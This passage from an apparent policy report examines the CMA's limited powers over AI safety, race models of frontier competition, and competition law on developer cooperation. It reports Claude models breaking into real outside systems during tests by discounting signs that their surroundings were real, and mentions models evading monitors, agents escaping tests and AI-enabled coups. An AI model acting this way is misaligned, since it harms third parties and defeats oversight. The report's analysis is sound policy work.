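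The CMA might learn that such a model exists by issuing an information notice, if the model gave its developer an advantage over competitors. But a competition authority would see rivals' lack of access as the problem, and the natural remedy would be to let them use the model. If the developer could not yet control the model, sharing it would increase the danger.

The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A company cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so any useful check must come before release. The MPs note that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

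The CMA cannot delay the release of an open model on safety grounds. Its principles of access and diversity give it some reason to welcome such a release, because small firms can build on an open model without a large developer's permission. Consumer law adds little, because the right to digital content of satisfactory quality generally depends on the consumer having paid, so it would not normally cover a free download. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of "good actors". This might be sensible for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but the CMA would want to know who decides which companies qualify as good actors.

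### Liability

The CMA could do more about who pays when AI causes harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. This is partly a problem of bargaining power, which competition law is designed to address.

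For example, a clinic might pay £20,000 a year for an AI agent under a contract that limits the developer's liability to that amount. If the agent leaks patients' records and the clinic has to pay them £500,000, the developer bears at most 4 per cent of the loss. If the CMA had designated the developer for the service, it could require fair and reasonable terms that made the developer responsible for faults it could have prevented. The developer would then have a financial reason to protect the patients, who are not its customers.

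A rule about contract terms can therefore correct part of an externality, which competition alone would not do. But it depends on a customer who is liable to the victims and can recover the money from the developer. It would not help if a criminal used a model to attack a power network, because the criminal would not bring a claim against the developer. The CMA also cannot give victims a new right to sue the developer themselves, so Parliament or the courts would have to create one.

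### Whistleblowers

Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees opened the Commons hearing on 13 October by explaining why they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to the companies' representatives, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee later listed weak whistleblower protection among its ten gaps.

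British employment law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a danger to anyone's health or safety. An employer cannot lawfully dismiss them for it or use a confidentiality agreement to silence them. They can report to their employer or to a public body on an official list, which includes the CMA. To be protected when they report to a listed body, they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's field, which for the CMA is competition and the interests of consumers.

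An engineer could therefore tell the CMA, with legal protection, that her company was hiding a dangerous fault from people who buy its AI agent. A report that an unreleased model had learned to evade its monitors would also concern a danger to safety, but would probably fall outside the CMA's remit. She would still be protected if she told her employer or, under stricter conditions, someone else. Ministers could make such reports easier without a new Act by adding a body with expertise in AI safety to the list of bodies that can receive them. However, the law does not usually protect people who work abroad, as most employees of American developers do.

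The CMA also pays informants up to £250,000 for evidence of a cartel. An engineer might qualify for a reward if she revealed that several developers had secretly agreed to cut back their testing, but she would not if her own company had done so alone.

### The ten gaps compared

| Gap | Nearest CMA power | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risks | None | Not at all |
| Access to models | Information notices and tests | Partly, when a digital markets case needs the result |
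| Independent verification | Skilled person reports; action against misleading claims | Partly, mainly for claims that matter to users |
| Internal use, training and containment | Information notices | Barely: the CMA might learn of a model but could not make the developer contain it |
| Safety evidence before release | Tests during a competition case | Barely: the developer can release the model without approval |
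| Incident reporting | Information notices and compliance reports | Barely: the CMA usually has to know of an incident before it can ask |
| Power to halt | Interim measures; court orders against websites and apps | Partly, if the company may have broken competition or consumer law |
| Irreversible release | None | Not at all |
| Liability | Rules on fair contract terms | Partly, where a customer can recover its losses from the developer |
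| Whistleblowers | Protected reports to the CMA; rewards for exposing cartels | Partly, for competition and consumer matters |

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

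The CMA had no say beforehand in how Anthropic ran these tests. Even if it had designated Anthropic for Claude, its rules would have had to benefit Claude's users, but the people at risk owned systems that had nothing to do with the tests.

A statutory safety regulator could have set conditions for any test of a model's hacking ability. For example, it could have required someone outside the test team to confirm that the model could not reach the internet, and a person to watch the model and stop the test if the model went beyond its limits. The independent check would have targeted the fault that Anthropic reported, although a checker can also miss a wrong setting.

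The regulator would also have needed authority over an American company. Parliament could make safe testing a condition of selling Claude in Britain, as Byrne's argument about imports suggests. But British inspectors could not enter a laboratory in California without permission, so they would have to rely on documents, outside auditors or help from the US authorities.

Once someone noticed the break-ins, a safety regulator could have required a report within a day, ordered Anthropic to suspend similar tests, and checked that the owners of the affected systems had been told. The CMA would have had no right to a report. It also could not have used interim measures, because running a test badly is not a breach of competition law. A court order against Claude's website or app would have cut off customers without stopping a test inside the company.

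The CMA would have had more scope to act after Anthropic disclosed the incidents, because a model that ignores signs that its surroundings are real could also harm customers. Someone who lets an agent manage their files needs to know if it might delete real ones, mistaking them for part of an exercise. If the models involved also powered consumer products, the CMA could have asked Anthropic for evidence that its descriptions of those products were accurate. It could have ordered a demonstration if it had been considering designating the company. But at most it could have required better information for users, and it could not have made Anthropic retrain the models or improve its test environments.

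A safety regulator could have taken the test logs and asked AISI to check Anthropic's conclusions, including its finding that the models had not tried to conceal anything. It could have made the company fix the fault and pass a new inspection before resuming testing. It could also have told other developers what had gone wrong, much as air accident investigators publish their findings so that airlines can avoid the same failure.

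Criminal law would not easily fill this role. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the main hacking offence only if they know the access is unauthorised, and engineers who believed their model was in a simulation would not have known. Anthropic published its account although no British law required it to. If Smith is right about the amendment to the cyber bill, ministers might one day be able to demand such an account from a developer that supplies an essential service.

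## Would more competition make AI developers take more risks?

The CMA has little authority over AI safety, but its ordinary work could affect how safe AI is. It tries to prevent a few large firms from dominating markets, either by separating them or by helping their rivals compete. In most industries, this process, called deconcentration, leads to lower prices and better products. Among frontier AI developers, it might also lead to a faster and more dangerous race. If so, successful competition policy would increase the need for the frontier AI bill that the UK lacks.

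The argument has five steps:

1. Safety work uses time and computing power that a developer could spend on making its models more capable.
2. The developer that reaches a new level of capability first earns much more than those that follow.
3. A developer can therefore afford only as much caution as its lead over the next developer allows.
4. More rivals, or closer ones, shrink that lead.
5. Deconcentration creates more rivals or brings them closer, so it makes developers less careful.

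Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend four months testing a new model. It can finish the tests and still release first. If a competition remedy helps the rival cut the gap to two months, the rival will release first if the developer runs the same tests.

There is good reason to think safety work is costly, but it isn't always. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. But a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Tests for rare or extreme dangers add expense with less commercial benefit, because customers seldom notice whether a developer has done them. How much a developer gains by releasing first depends on the market, since one that releases a month late loses little if customers can easily switch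 to it.

### A mathematical version of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

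A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams do not know how skilled either of them is, µ and enmity both equal 1, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. A win is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI works half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to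 change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

With five teams, the same cut in safety gains a team 0.005 and loses it only 0.002, because each team would have won a fifth of the time. All the teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Extra rivals lead the teams to take more risks here because a team that rarely wins has little to lose by making its own AI dangerous. Safety in this case equals µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity would therefore make two teams completely safe and cut the risk with five teams to 60 per cent.

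If the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them (again up to 1). Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 times 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. This formalizes the idea that a developer can use its lead to be safer. When µ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams but a sixth with five.

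The table shows the chance of disaster in two kinds of race, calculated using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. In the tight race, µ is 1, so a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping its precautions, and enmity is 1. In the loose race, µ is 5, so skill matters much more, and enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Tight race, two teams | Tight race, five teams | Loose race, two teams | Loose race, five teams |
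|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk in the loose race, but never in the tight one. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The loose race is more dangerous when teams also know each other's skill, because a leader that can see a close competitor takes risks to stay ahead. Real developers are somewhere between these cases, since they can test each other's released models but know much less about unreleased ones.

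The model assumes that one team wins everything and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, frontier developers often release similar AI systems within weeks of each other, and any of those systems could do harm. The model also leaves out customers, so it cannot show whether buyers would reward a careful developer.

### When extra rivals matter less

The gap between competitors may matter more than their number. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries racing to use a risky technology. It finds that a country that is behind will not use the technology before catching up if that country is not very capable, or if the two sides are only moderately hostile. Helping it catch up could therefore turn a cautious follower into a second source of danger. The same might be true of companies, although a company that falls behind can go bankrupt,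 so it may be more desperate than a country.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests instead, as its title indicates, that competition can lead developers to take more risks. In games of this type, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a company advances 1 step in a round if it develops safely and 1.5 steps if it does not. Each unsafe round adds to its chance of losing all its winnings at the end. If that chance cannot exceed about 51 per cent, and each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. However, an unsafe company in this game risks only its own winnings, whereas frontier AI is a public concern because it could harm others.

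One model suggests that the most dangerous number of developers is two. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the least restrained developer determines the chance of a catastrophe, which would harm all of them. A single developer has no rival to beat, so it stays fairly safe. Adding a second raises the risk, but each further developer lowers it, because a small cut in safety is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. By Polborn's formula, however, moving from two developers to three helps only if even the most reckless one values winning less than it fears a catastrophe.

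Polborn reached the opposite conclusion a year later in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk rises. The two papers make different assumptions about what firms give up for safety. In the earlier one, a safeguard takes no resources to build but makes the product less powerful, while in the later one it uses up money and computing power. Frontier developers face both trade-offs, so neither paper settles the question.

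*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares how the number of developers and the reward for being first affect the risk of catastrophe. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe would hurt all of them, but a laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. Gan assumes that three racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and calculates the other cases from that figure.

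| Market | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 75% (assumed) |
| Four or five laboratories | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with arriving first half as decisive | 49% |
| Three laboratories under one common limit on speed | 6% |

These percentages describe an imagined scenario, but the comparison between them is useful. Halving the importance of arriving first reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three laboratories. Gan suggests that being first matters less when customers can switch to a later model. A competition authority can help customers to switch, so it might be able to slow the race without reducing the number of developers. One laboratory slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less. If one of the three slowed to the common limit, its rivals would slow down only partly and the risk would still be 57 per cent.

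*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar view of first-mover advantage by studying when two firms release their products. In the simplest version of the model, a firm that waits can test its AI and find any fault. Suppose the firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55 per cent. Serving the whole market with a safe AI earns £100 million in each period, while an unsafe one costs £100 million in damages. Releasing without testing therefore loses £10 million on average, so both firms would do better to wait.

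But a firm that releases alone keeps 80 per cent of the later market instead of half. This is worth an extra £13.5 million on average, which is more than the expected loss, so both firms release untested products. If the first firm kept only 60 per cent of the later market, its advantage would be worth £4.5 million and both firms would wait. Choi and colleagues also find that competition can have the opposite effect when testing is unreliable, because each firm may hold back and let the other discover the dangers.

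Two firms might restrain each other without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that always race if the danger is low, but may both slow down if it is high enough to threaten their future profits. Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its most capable AI models, since it can build a large lead before its rival responds. It would probably also be harder to sustain with more than two firms, because each would have more rivals to watch.

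### The dangers of a single winner

A monopoly is not necessarily safer than a competitive market, because a monopolist also gains from releasing a dangerous product if other people bear most of the harm. Choi and colleagues calculate when a single developer would choose the release date that is best for society. A developer whose customers gain as much from the product as it earns in profit would choose that date only if it had to pay for half of any harm. If it expects to pay for only a tenth, it will tend to release too early, even without rivals.

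A monopolist's mistakes would also affect everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting GP surgeries. In its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024), the CMA treats a diversity of AI suppliers as a source of resilience, especially in fields such as finance, healthcare and defence.

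Whether more developers protect people depends on the type of failure. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If one developer supplies everyone, there is a 2 per cent chance that all customers are affected together. If five independent developers each supply a fifth of the market, the chance of that is almost zero, but the chance that at least one developer fails is nearly 10 per cent. Five suppliers are clearly better if the failure is an outage, but worse if one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone release an engineered virus.

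Control over very powerful AI could be dangerous even if the technology worked perfectly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, especially if nobody else had similarly capable systems. A single developer would also have more bargaining power with elected governments. Reynolds already fears that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it regulates them. If one of several developers left, another might stay and serve British customers, but a monopolist's threat to leave would be much harder to resist.

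Under a monopoly, customers would also lose the power to leave a careless supplier, which is why the CMA expects competition to encourage safety. But customers may not use that power. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, expects that the way developers make money could either increase or reduce demand for AI safety and security.

Choi and colleagues point out that several competition authorities, including the CMA, have published reports on these models, but that none has systematically studied how competition affects safety. The CMA has therefore given a reason to expect competition to make products safer without testing whether it could instead lead to a race between developers.

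### Evidence from banks, hospitals and garages

Nobody can test whether competition makes AI developers take more risks by comparing the number of developers with the number of AI catastrophes. Banking is the closest industry in which economists have tested the question many times. Like AI developers, banks can raise their profits by taking risks, and their failures harm outsiders. A bank with little competition expects good profits for years and would lose them if it failed, so it has a reason to be careful. Competition reduces those future profits, which may make a gamble more attractive.

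Michael Keeley tested this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), using large American banks from a period when new laws were exposing them to more competition. Banks with more market power kept more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), by Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin, used the fact that American states let in outside banks at different times, and found that greater competition reduced banks' profits and made them riskier.

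John Boyd, Gianni De Nicoló and Abu Al-Jalal found in 2006 that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, both among about 2,500 small American banks and in a separate group of banks in 134 countries. One explanation is that banks with market power charge higher interest, so their borrowers need riskier projects to repay the loans.

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016), by Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between the two overall. Each study's result depended partly on how competition and stability were measured. This casts doubt on any general rule that competition causes recklessness. However, banks work under strict capital rules, and none of them wins the whole market by lending first, so the evidence does not test what happens in a race for a very large prize.

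Research on other services suggests that the effect of competition on quality depends partly on who suffers when quality falls. In 2006 the government made it easier for English patients to choose their hospital, while the prices that hospitals received stayed fixed. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared areas before and after the reform. They found that patients became less likely to die in areas where hospitals faced more competition, relative to other areas, and found no increase in costs.

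Vehicle testing in New York State shows the opposite effect. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, even though other people breathe the exhaust. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Because customers wanted leniency, their ability to switch made these garages less careful.

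Greater competition could make AI products safer for their users while increasing the danger to everyone else. A company that buys an AI agent wants it to protect the company's files, so competition should encourage that kind of safety. But the same company may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even if it also refuses fewer requests from criminals.

### What developers promise if a rival is careless

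Each AI developer's safety policy states what protections the company will use as its models become more dangerous. Several of these policies allow for the possibility that a rival will do less, which is more direct evidence that developers respond to each other.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the level of risk had changed. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

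Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presents its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that Google's use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Meta's model would not meet that test if a rival had already released one with the same dangerous ability, so another company's careless release could weaken the limits on Meta without any change to its policy.

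Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but let it lower those requirements if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without such safeguards. The new version dropped the general commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

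These clauses support the view that pressure from rivals can reduce safety, but they are triggered by a rival's behaviour, not its size or market share. Each new frontier developer is one more company that could trigger them. If every rival had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 19 per cent with two rivals and 41 per cent with five. A new rival with strict safeguards would add much less risk, but competition law gives the CMA no reason to prefer it to one without them.

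### Computing power, models and users

Whether a competition remedy would speed up the race between AI developers depends on what it gives rivals. Better access to inputs such as computing power can let more companies develop frontier models, while better access to customers changes who earns money from those models.

| Remedy | Direct effect | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or fairer access to computing power | More companies can train advanced models | Faster if it brings new developers to the frontier |
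| Paid access to a leading model over the internet | More companies can build products on it | Little change, unless rivals use its answers to train their own models |
| Access to a leading model's weights or research | Followers catch up | Uncertain: a lead is worth less, but there are more capable developers |
| Blocking a merger of two frontier developers | Both stay in the race | Faster than if they had merged |
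| Easier switching, fair defaults and portable data | Customers can move to other suppliers | Uncertain: an early lead lasts less long, but a better model wins customers sooner |

Computing power has the clearest connection with the number of developers, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. But a remedy that made it cheaper would not necessarily be harmful. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which explains the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, notes that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can afford to spend more on both speed and safety. The effect would depend largely on whether the cheaper computing power went to existing developers or brought in new ones. The cloud investigations that the CMA shelved in March 2026 were the ones most likely to have affected the price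 of computing power.

In theory, sharing research could slow the race. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the pace of the common limit. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, so part of the race would remain. Foreign rivals and criminals could also use what they published. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open models to reduce first-mover advantage, but their model does not include criminals who might misuse these systems.

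Remedies that help customers switch have two opposing effects. When customers can switch easily, a developer that releases a model three months late can still win them back, so it has less reason to skip its tests. But a developer with a slightly better model can also win customers from an established firm more quickly, so all developers have a stronger reason to improve their models. For example, a rival to Copilot would gain more from building a better assistant if a CMA rule opened Microsoft's software to it.

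The first effect is more likely to outweigh the second if early customers would otherwise stay for years, as they might with an assistant that remembers their work. The data portability rule that the CMA imposed on Google in June 2026 reduces this lock-in, but only for search history. If customers already switch freely, as many programmers do between AI tools, making it easier will change little. None of the models discussed here includes both effects in enough detail to show which would be larger in a particular market.

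### How much could Britain change?

Britain accounts for 3 to 4 per cent of the world economy, and probably for a similar share of a global AI company's sales. Suppose a developer makes 4 per cent of its sales in Britain, and the CMA halves the advantage of being first in the British market. The developer's worldwide advantage from being first would then fall by only 2 per cent.

In Gan's model with three laboratories, each will accept another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. The threshold is 8.3 on Gan's scale. Cutting the advantage of being first by 2 per cent would lower it to about 8.1, while a common limit on speed would lower it to 0.25. British rules on defaults or switching would therefore barely speed up or slow down the race between developers.

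The effect would be larger if companies applied British rules everywhere, but they often make a change only where the law requires it. When EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them in the EU and kept its old system in most other countries. A developer could likewise apply a British rule about its chatbot only in the UK.

Britain has even less influence over the supply of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent. A CMA rule about data centres in Britain would therefore affect only a small part of the computing power developers use. The CMA also has little influence over Chinese developers of open-weight models, although they are one source of competitive pressure on American developers.

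Merger control is different because a company often cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In 2022 Meta accepted a CMA order to sell Giphy, an American library of short animations, and sold the entire business the following year. In 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and allowed a revised deal only after Activision agreed to sell its cloud gaming rights for most of the world to Ubisoft.

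The CMA could therefore have the most influence on the race if two frontier developers wanted to merge. Blocking the merger would preserve choice for customers and stop more power from concentrating in one company. But it would also keep an extra competitor in the race, which increases the danger in most of the models, though not in Polborn's if the developers fear a catastrophe enough. The CMA could not approve a harmful merger just because it might slow the race, unless ministers directed it to on national security grounds.

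## Does competition law stop developers from cooperating on safety?

A common limit on speed greatly reduced the danger in Gan's model of the race, but rival companies may break the law if they agree on one. Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 bans anti-competitive agreements. The CMA can impose the same fines as for abuse of dominance, and anyone harmed can sue for damages. A prohibited agreement is also void, so no developer could enforce it against the others in court.

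### What counts as an agreement

Chapter I prohibits agreements between businesses that may affect trade within the UK and have as their "object or effect" the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition. It also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without promising each other anything. The 2024 Act extended the ban to agreements that companies carry out entirely abroad, if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect in the UK. The ban could therefore apply to an agreement that three Californian companies sign in San Francisco.

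In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101, the EU rule they describe as very similar to Chapter I. An informal understanding between companies is enough to break Article 101, even if they never carry it out. The same is true in Britain, because British courts still generally follow EU rulings from before Brexit took full effect.

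Public statements can also count as unlawful coordination. When container shipping lines publicly announced future price rises, the European Commission took the preliminary view that they were breaking Article 101, although it had found no direct agreement or secret contact. Each line could learn from the announcements what its rivals were about to do. Hua and Belfield point out that a company may still adapt to what its competitors say, provided it makes its own decision.

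Developers have begun to make conditional offers in public. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A competition authority could treat that statement as an invitation to coordinate, and matching statements from rivals as acceptance. A general call for caution carries much less legal risk because it does not tell rivals when any product will appear.

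Companies can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information, even if they never discuss what to do with it. In February 2025 the CMA fined four banks more than £100 million because their traders had shared information about UK government bonds in private chatrooms. For AI developers, sensitive information would include prices, release dates, spending on computing power and the abilities of unreleased models.

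Safety cooperation tends to need some of this information. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) shows why with a simple game between two companies. Being careful is worth 10 to a company if its rival is also careful and nothing if the rival is not. Being careless is worth 8 if the rival is careful and 3 if both are careless. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if the company is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies be open about their plans because this reduces their uncertainty about each other, but competition law protects that uncertainty.

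### Object and effect

Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that the CMA does not have to prove that they did. Lawyers call these restrictions "by object". Hua and Belfield's examples include price fixing, limits on output, and payments to a competitor to delay a product. For any other agreement, the CMA must show a harmful effect by comparing the market with how it would probably have developed without the agreement.

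An agreement with a good motive can still restrict competition by object. Irish beef processors had too many slaughterhouses, so in 2002 they agreed, with government support, that some would pay others to leave the industry. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this agreement restricted competition by object, even if its purpose was to rescue the industry.

Limits on technology can fall into the same category. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier than they might have been, whereas a pause in AI development would aim to make products safer. But the Competition Act lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment" as examples of what it prohibits, and a pause would do at least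 two of those things.

### Three developers agree to wait

Suppose three developers together make 70 per cent of British sales of frontier models. They agree not to release any model above a set level of hacking ability until an outside laboratory has tested and passed it. Each test takes three months.

This is an agreement between businesses, and it affects trade in Britain because all three sell there. The CMA would probably call it a restriction by object, since three competitors have agreed to keep products off the market. The developers would reply that they have agreed on a minimum standard of quality, as manufacturers often do, and that anyone who passes the test can sell immediately. This argument might succeed, because a court would consider the agreement's content, aims and context. If it did, the CMA could still try to prove that the agreement harmed competition in effect. It would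 have a good case if the developers would otherwise have released their models three months sooner.

Individuals would also need to be careful, because under the Enterprise Act a person who agrees that competing companies will limit their supply can go to prison for up to five years. The offence does not apply if the companies publish the details in an official gazette before they carry out the arrangement, so doing this would make an agreement much safer for the executives.

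If Chapter I applied, the developers could still claim an exemption under section 9 of the Competition Act, but they would have to prove that their agreement meets all of the section's four conditions. Companies seldom manage this for a restriction by object.

The agreement must first improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress. A model that is harder to misuse is arguably a better product. The developers would have to show that the test reliably finds dangerous abilities and that they fix what it finds. Hua and Belfield note that companies must establish how likely and how large each benefit is, and when it would arrive, but this would be hard to do when the benefit is preventing a kind of disaster that has never happened.

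Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefit, and the joint delay can fail this condition because of the externality problem. Suppose customers would pay £30 million to have the models three months earlier, and testing saves them £12 million in expected losses from hacking. Testing also removes a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that would do £200 billion of damage to other people in Britain, an expected saving of £200 million. The country gains £182 million overall from the agreement, but the customers lose £18 million.

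Competition law normally requires an agreement to compensate the customers it harms. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2020 to the fees that shops paid when customers used Visa and Mastercard cards. It held that any benefit to cardholders could not make up for the harm to shops. By the same reasoning, the £200 million that testing saves everyone else would not count, and the joint delay would fail the test.

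Even if the CMA counted those benefits, the result would depend on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of the attack were one in 20,000, preventing it would be worth only £10 million. The total benefit would then be £22 million, which is less than the £30 million cost of the delay.

The third condition is that the restrictions must be indispensable. The CMA would ask why each developer could not test its own models independently. The developers have a strong answer, because a developer that waited alone could lose customers to a rival that did not wait. They would still have to choose the least restrictive version that worked. A limit on hacking ability is easier to justify than a limit on general capability, and the agreement should end after a fixed period. If a developer whose model had passed the test had to wait for the other two to pass, the agreement would almost certainly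 fail this condition, because it would hold back an acceptable product.

Finally, the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. These three would still compete on price and on less capable models, and other developers would make 30 per cent of sales. But those other developers could release untested models, which weakens the agreement's protection. If they all joined, people would be safer, but customers would have no other supplier during the delay. Hua and Belfield face the same difficulty when they advise developers to cooperate widely enough to reduce the pressure to race while leaving enough competition to satisfy the law.

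Developers may also be able to rely on *Wouters* (2002), in which the European Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. Such a rule falls outside the ban, so it does not need an exemption. However, the bar was using powers the state had given it. Three private companies have no such powers, and AISI could not give them any because it has none itself.

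### Cooperation that leaves releases alone

Most proposals for cooperation on safety do not involve holding back a product. Companies can usually make them lawful by leaving out commercial details.

For example, OpenAI could tell its competitors how its agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and which safeguard failed. The competitors could then check their own systems, and customers would lose nothing. But if OpenAI added that repairs would delay its next model until March, a rival could safely postpone its own release or raise its prices. A neutral body could collect the reports and remove such details before passing them on.

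Common test methods raise few problems if any developer can use them and each remains free to decide what to do with the results. They would cause more trouble if the largest companies chose a test that only they could afford, because this would shut out smaller developers. Joint safety research is also generally lawful if each company can continue its own work. Since 2023 a British order has automatically exempted many joint research agreements, but for competitors the exemption generally requires a combined market share of no more than 25 per cent. Leading developers may exceed that share, and would then have to assess for themselves whether the agreement is lawful.

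Developers already cooperate on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. The same year the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced an agreement to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers it a weakness that the joint tests covered only models already released. Testing each other's unreleased models would find problems earlier, but it would also show each company what its competitor was about to launch. An independent tester could avoid this by reporting only the dangers it finds.

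### How large is the obstacle?

Askell and colleagues think careful companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. They stress that developers can agree to invest in safety and still compete in research and development. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also concludes that joint activities can benefit consumers if the companies follow the right procedures. Hua and Belfield think most of the cooperation they studied should be lawful if companies design it well, but they see a real danger in the "Assist Clause" of OpenAI's 2018 charter. In this clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

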